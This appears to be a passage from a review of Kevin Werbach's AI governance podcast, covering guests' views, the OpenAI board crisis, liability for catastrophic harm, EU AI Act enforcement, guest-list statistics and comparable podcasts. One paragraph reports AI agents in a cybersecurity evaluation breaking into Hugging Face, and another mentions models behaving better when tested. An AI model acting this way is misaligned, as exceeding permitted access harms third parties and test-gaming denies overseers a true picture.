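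### Whether a company can restrain itself

Helen Toner has direct experience of the problem Kapor describes. From 2021 to 2023 she sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit, which had legal control of the company. In November 2023 she and other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Most employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and he was back within days. Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

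The two women then argued in The Economist that OpenAI's "experiment in self-governance" was not enough to serve the public good without regulation, and expressed concern about the effect of profit incentives on AI companies, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Toner discussed the lessons of the failed dismissal on the podcast on 19 September 2024. According to Werbach's notes, she and Werbach also discussed the government's role and structures for auditing and approving the AI that companies deploy.

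The OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Sam Altman is a problem for anyone who relies on corporate structure, because few boards have had a clearer legal right to put a mission above profit. It does not show that every board will fail. The directors gave the public little explanation at the time, and a better-prepared board might have kept more of the staff on its side. The journalist Karen Hao, another of Werbach's guests, attributes OpenAI's rise partly to Altman's singular ability to raise money. If she is right, the directors were trying to remove the person the company's finances most depended on.

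Later changes at OpenAI also suggest that a board needs outside help. In 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview about the company's restructuring, Tyler Whitmer discussed terms that state attorneys general had forced on its for-profit arm. He also discussed a safety committee with real powers and the near-identical membership of the non-profit and for-profit boards. This overlap means that directors who sit on both boards have to supervise their own decisions.

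Customers can also resist a company's policies. Michael Horowitz discussed the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon on 26 March 2026, and Werbach presents it in his notes as a case study in the fragile relationship between Silicon Valley and the defence establishment. A developer can forbid certain uses of its own model, but a military that dislikes the terms can look for another supplier. Unlike other customers, the government can also change the law that the developer works under. Wagner's idea of using public procurement to raise standards works only if the government wants higher standards than the developer does.

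Horowitz, who has worked in the Defense Department twice, argues that militaries have, in some ways, stronger incentives than any other institution to get AI governance right. This is plausible for reliability, since a weapon that misfires endangers the force using it, but it applies less to harm to civilians. He also sees tensions between speed, effectiveness and meaningful human control. A system that has to stop a missile within seconds leaves no time for an officer to review each shot.

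Little binding law covers military AI. The EU AI Act exempts military systems, and the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, whose principal author was Horowitz, does not bind the governments that endorse it. In his own episode, Carson said he expects AI to shorten the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, and warned that the US military tends to look for technical solutions to human problems.

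### Catastrophic risk

These guests mostly address catastrophic risk indirectly. Only Carson's episode notes, out of nine sets, mention it. According to The Road to Accountable AI, his organisation tries to bridge the gap between people concerned with immediate harms and those concerned with catastrophic safety risks. That aim is as much a political strategy as a view about the risk, and the notes don't estimate how likely a catastrophe is or describe how one might happen.

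Toner's episode has "AI Safety" in its title, but Werbach's short summary, which may omit much of the 41-minute conversation, refers only to the positive and negative outcomes of advances in AI. The notes link to her TED talk, *How to Govern AI, Even if it's Hard to Predict*, whose title suggests an approach that doesn't depend on forecasting particular disasters. Wagner came close to the subject when she criticised SB 1047, a bill written with very large harms in mind.

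The omission matters because the case for lawsuits weakens as the possible harm grows. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion is considering a release with a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can't pay out more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million. The threat of a lawsuit gives it reason to spend up to $100 million on prevention, when spending up to $1 billion could be worthwhile for society. Insurance helps only up to the limit of the policy. Carson's rules on design have a clear advantage for harms this large, if regulators can tell which designs are dangerous.

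### How the positions have fared

The EU's provisional agreement to delay several deadlines for high-risk systems gives Ball and Thierer some support. Legislators came to think that companies could not meet the original timetable, or should not have to. Tudorache's side can reply that adjusting a law is better than abandoning it, and a delay is weak evidence of whether the duties are worth having once they apply.

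The rules on general-purpose models have moved faster, although legislators added them late. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore enforce the part of the Act that addresses Ball's complaint about generative AI.

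In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. No customer had deployed the agents, so neither a procurement standard nor rules that cover only deployment would have addressed the danger. The break-in is therefore good evidence for Carson's view that regulation should start earlier. The EU's Act may also have a gap here, since some lawyers think its research exemption covers such testing, as The Next Web reported in October 2026.

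Ball's prediction has also done well. California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). This is not quite the private lawsuit he had in mind, since the plaintiff is a state and not an injured customer, but the case concerns the actions of agents and did not have to wait for a federal AI law. Wagner can point to METR, a private body that established much of what happened, although it did its work after the break-in and could not impose any penalty.

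### Werbach's own view

Werbach has usually presented accountability as necessary for AI to succeed. Introducing an October 2024 episode, he said that AI "won't reach its potential without accountability". The description of his Wharton webinar *Accountable AI* rules out "slowing or stopping AI development" as a goal.

In his August 2026 interview, according to Knowledge at Wharton's summary, he went beyond his case against self-regulation to discuss what more powerful AI requires of governments. *AI Safety Has Reached a Critical Point* (2026), the publication's summary of his October interview, refers to growing risks and says that government regulation "may be necessary to keep frontier AI in check". The wording is the publication's, so the "may" could be an editor's caution or Werbach's own.

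This looks like a change of emphasis more than a change of view. Werbach's definition of accountability always included somebody who can judge whether obligations have been met, and he had long regretted that people acted too slowly on Facebook. The webinar was also about organisations using AI, while the October interview was about the companies building the most capable models. Someone can want hospitals and banks to adopt AI faster and still want the state to supervise its developers. These aims conflict only if supervision means holding back a model that a developer is ready to train or release. If Werbach now accepts holding models back, he has changed his mind about slowing development, but it is unclear from the October summary whether he does.

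## The guest list and the show's place among AI governance podcasts

### Who the guests are

Werbach had released 68 interviews by 4 June 2026, not counting his solo introduction. The table sorts them by the guest's main employer when the episode came out.

| Guest's main employer | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 4 June) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that builds or uses AI | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Firm selling AI governance tools or advice | 6 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
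| Think tank, campaign group or other non-profit | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| University | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Author, journalist or investor | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Government or international body | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Law firm | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Not stated | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 28 | 13 | 68 |

Guests with several jobs count under the one the show used to introduce them. Richard Benjamins, formerly of the telecoms company Telefónica, and Trey Causey had left the jobs they came to discuss, so they count under their old employers. The one episode with two guests, both from the consulting firm McKinsey, counts once. The show lists Var Shankar without an employer.

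Some of these classifications are debatable. Deloitte and McKinsey are in the second row because both advise clients on making AI trustworthy. The software company SAS is in the first row, although it also sells governance services. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a government-backed non-profit, counts as government.

The guest list changed most in 2026, when firms that sell governance tools or advice supplied the guests for 7 of the first 13 interviews, up from 6 of 27 in 2024 and 3 of 28 in 2025. Over the same period, companies that build or use AI fell from a third of the interviews to one, with Tanvi Singh, whose start-up Ekta builds specialised models for governments and regulated industries. The 2026 guests no longer included any serving officials.

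With only thirteen interviews, a few different bookings would have changed the result. But the rise in sellers doesn't depend on the borderline cases. If Phil Dawson, who arranges insurance, and Henry Ajder, who advises on deepfakes, were not counted as sellers, the group would still account for 5 of the 13. One likely reason for the rise is that there is now more to sell. The fifth season covered certification, AI insurance and controls for agents, and the people who know most about these subjects tend to run companies that provide them.

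### What the list leaves out

No guest worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind at the time of the interview. Helen Toner had left OpenAI's board ten months before she appeared. The guest with the closest tie to one of these companies was Munmun De Choudhury, a computer scientist and professor at Georgia Tech who advises OpenAI as a member of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. She discussed chatbots and mental health in May 2026.

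This is a serious gap for a show about accountability, because several guests discuss what these companies should be required to do and nobody from the companies responds. People at the labs do give long interviews elsewhere. The 80,000 Hours Podcast interviewed Jan Leike when he co-led alignment work at OpenAI, and it has also interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. It isn't clear whether Werbach invited anyone from the three labs.

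Judging by titles and episode notes, none of the 68 interviews is mainly about catastrophic risk or technical alignment. Toner's comes closest. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, discussed the risks of powerful models that anyone can download, but Werbach's notes give at least as much space to their benefits. Michael Horowitz talked about weapons, which are lethal but not catastrophic in the sense safety researchers mean. The Wharton School's description of accountable AI emphasizes speeding up adoption, which helps explain the choice of topics, since a manager deciding whether to buy a hiring tool has little use for a discussion of how a future system might escape human control.

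Elham Tabassi of NIST, who appeared on launch day, is the only guest to have come on the show while serving as a US federal official. At least six others appeared after leaving federal posts, including Dean Ball, Brad Carson and DJ Patil, the first US Chief Data Scientist. Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones but can't explain what an agency is about to do.

The guest list also lacks the people AI governance is meant to protect. No guest was a trade unionist, and none came on as someone whom an AI system had turned down for a job or a loan. Wendy Gonzalez, a guest in December 2024, ran Sama, which supplied human workers to label data and check AI output. According to Werbach's notes, she addressed concerns about the ethics of employing people in developing countries for this work, but none of those workers has been a guest. Karen Hao, who has reported on the harm that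 cleaning up ChatGPT did to such workers, appeared five months later. By late 2026 Sama was liquidating and blaming lawsuits, according to a TIME report listed in Ctrl-Alt-Speech's *When The Chips Are Down*.

### "Alignment" in Navrina Singh's episode

Navrina Singh's episode of 13 June 2024, "AI Alignment in Practice", uses "alignment" in a different sense from safety research. In that field, the word means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend, including when it is capable enough to find ways round their instructions. The notes in The Road to Accountable AI's *Navrina Singh* (2024) describe helping companies "align and translate their systems" to include all stakeholders and comply with new global standards. The rest of the summary covers oversight, disclosure and AI literacy.

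A bank's lending model with full documentation, an approved purpose and a clean bias test would be aligned in Singh's sense. A safety researcher would still want to know whether the model had learned to recognise tests and behave better during them, which paperwork cannot show. Conversely, a model can do exactly what the bank intends and still break the law, if the bank intended something illegal.

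Singh uses the term "alignment" with care. In an interview with ICE, the company that owns the New York Stock Exchange, she said that Credo AI had worked out what alignment means from first principles, and that its software begins with the context of an AI system. She also said she wanted to "eradicate the word responsible", because responsibility should be part of how people build AI. Others in the field have their own versions of alignment, and Nelson and Green (2026) discuss one in *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance*, on an Oxford podcast. Singh's episode doesn't cover how researchers train models to be honest or how they detect deception.

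### Guests with something to sell

Nearly a quarter of the interviews are with people whose firms sell AI governance, but other guests had commercial interests too. Tanvi Singh, listed in the table as a builder of AI, argued on 19 March 2026 that you can't be accountable for decisions you don't control, and that companies rely on models they didn't train, don't own and can't explain. In Werbach's summary, she recommends specialised models under the organisation's own control, which her company, Ekta, sells. Blake Hall, whose company ID.me verifies people's identities online, told Werbach in December 2025 that generative AI was driving a surge in online fraud and that data breaches had made security questions obsolete. He wants people to carry a digital wallet that shares only the data a transaction needs. Some other guests had books to promote.

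This doesn't make the arguments wrong. Tanvi Singh spent two decades building and governing AI inside global banks, and a bank that can't explain a loan decision has a problem no matter who points it out. The bias is more in what guests don't say. Someone who sells monitoring software is unlikely to say that a company should drop the AI system it monitors, or that a spreadsheet would be enough.

Werbach wanted to hear from the people building solutions, and in this field they usually sell them. A ban on vendors would have excluded Shea Brown on auditing and Walter Haydock on certification, and the show notes at least disclose each guest's company. To balance the vendors, the show needs enough guests who buy these products or study whether they work, which is why the change in 2026 matters. The fourth season had guests from Mastercard, AstraZeneca and Standard Chartered, which all have to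 operate under the governance they adopt. The fifth had no comparable guest, although Katie Fowler's survey of nearly 3,000 companies partly made up for this.

Listeners can give more weight to what guests say against their own interests. Haydock admits that AI audits are still mostly manual, and Dawson admits that insurers lack claims data. Ajder advises organisations on deepfakes, yet he warned Werbach that detection tools and watermarks have limits. He also thinks the usual advice on spotting fakes is harmful because it makes people overconfident in their ability to spot them.

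The vendors also appear on each other's shows. Krishna Gade, a guest in November 2024, runs Fiddler, which makes tools for monitoring and explaining AI models. He interviews Navrina Singh on the company's own programme in *GRC in Generative AI with Navrina Singh*. Some guests still keep talking to the same people, a habit that experts had described to Werbach and that was part of why he started the podcast.

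Werbach's show advertises Wharton's paid course on accountable AI in the notes for at least 13 episodes, including every interview from 13 June to 31 October 2024, the months before and just after the course first opened. Werbach used the advert again in April 2025, in the notes for an interview with Eric Bradlow, a vice dean at Wharton. It does not appear in the notes from May 2025 to April 2026. Such advertising is ordinary for a university, but it gives Werbach a reason to present AI governance as a skill that managers can learn in a few weeks. It gives him no obvious reason to favour one guest's product over another's.

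### How many people listen

There is little good evidence of the show's reach. A copy of its Apple Podcasts page from before the fifth season began in March 2026 shows 25 ratings, averaging 5 out of 5. A copy from late April also shows 25, so the season's first seven episodes seem to have brought in no new ones. Most listeners never rate a podcast, those who do tend to be fans, and before the launch Werbach asked his readers to rate this one. A show with 25 ratings could have a few hundred listeners or many thousands.

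In autumn 2025, the podcast database Rephonic listed 31 ratings for Werbach's show and reported that it ranked 170th among technology podcasts on Apple in the United States and 96th in Canada, though chart positions can change within days. The show had 10 subscribers and 45 plays on Castbox in December 2025, probably mostly because Castbox is a much smaller app.

Press coverage has come mostly from Philadelphia and from Penn. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote about the podcast and the paid course together in June 2024, and the Wharton Accountable AI Lab lists that article on its website beside one on the show's launch. Guests' employers also supply some publicity. BABL AI, for example, filed Werner's post about Brown's appearance under company news. The guest list is better evidence of Werbach's standing, since it includes a negotiator of the EU AI Act and the main author of the US AI Action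 Plan, but it doesn't show who listens to the podcast.

### Other podcasts on AI governance

Several podcasts cover neighbouring ground. The lengths in the table are typical and vary from episode to episode.

| Podcast | Host | Usual guest | Length | Main audience | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Road to Accountable AI | Kevin Werbach, Wharton | Corporate AI governance lead or founder | About 35 minutes | Managers and advisers | Rarely |
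| The AI Policy Podcast | Gregory Allen, Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | Official or policy expert; often Allen alone on the news | Half an hour to an hour | People in technology and security policy | Sometimes, mainly through national security |
| Pondering AI | Kimberly Nevala, SAS | Researcher, ethicist or author | About 45 minutes | Business and general listeners | Rarely |
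| TechTank | Nicol Turner Lee, Brookings Institution | Policy expert or non-profit leader | About half an hour | People interested in public policy | Rarely |
| Scaling Laws | Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, Lawfare | Legal scholar, policy expert or AI company employee | 45 minutes to an hour | Lawyers and policy staff | Regularly |
| The 80,000 Hours Podcast | Rob Wiblin and Luisa Rodriguez | Researcher on a large global problem | Often two hours or more | People choosing work on such problems | Central subject |

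Werbach's show is the most useful of these podcasts for learning what happens inside companies. The AI Policy Podcast and Scaling Laws cover many of the laws his guests mention from the perspective of Washington or the courts, so a compliance officer could learn from them what a new rule requires. Werbach's guests could explain how a company assigned the work of complying with it.

Pondering AI is the closest in subject to Werbach's podcast. Its publisher, SAS, employs Reggie Townsend, who was Werbach's guest in September 2024. Pondering AI covers a wider range of ways AI affects people, and its conversations are less often with an executive describing a programme. TechTank gives more attention to who benefits from AI. In Brookings' *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026), Turner Lee and Vilas Dhar discuss an inclusive future and how to fund "AI for all".

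Listeners who want voices missing from Werbach's list could try Accelerating AI Ethics, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, which aims to include civil society as well as industry, government and academia. Wharton's own Where AI Works is more about using AI than governing it. The 80,000 Hours Podcast is the obvious choice for catastrophic risk, but one episode can last as long as four of Werbach's, which is a drawback for a busy manager.

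### Where to start

Werbach's podcast is most useful to people whose employers have just made them responsible for AI governance, and to the lawyers and consultants who advise them. It is a poor introduction to how AI models work, and a worse one to the question of whether advanced AI is safe.

A newcomer could begin with Caroline Louveaux of Mastercard, who describes a complete programme, and then hear Causey, who appeared a week later and explains why such programmes struggle. Shameek Kundu of the AI Verify Foundation is a good third choice. According to Werbach's summary of the June 2025 episode, Kundu argues that companies should test the whole application where people will use it, not just the model inside it. For example, a model that summarises medical notes well in general may still fail on one hospital's abbreviations. Kundu's foundation ran a pilot that paired hospitals, banks and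 others with specialist testing firms.

On regulation, Ball and Carson make a good pair because they want such different things. Jaime Banks, who studies how people see their AI companions, is worth hearing because corporate guests seldom discuss that subject. In May 2025 she told Werbach about the real sense of loss users can feel when a companion app shuts down, and suggested a bill of rights for them. Dragos Tudorache's episode is less of a priority because he spoke before the EU AI Act came into force, and some of his practical advice to businesses may no longer fit the timetable.
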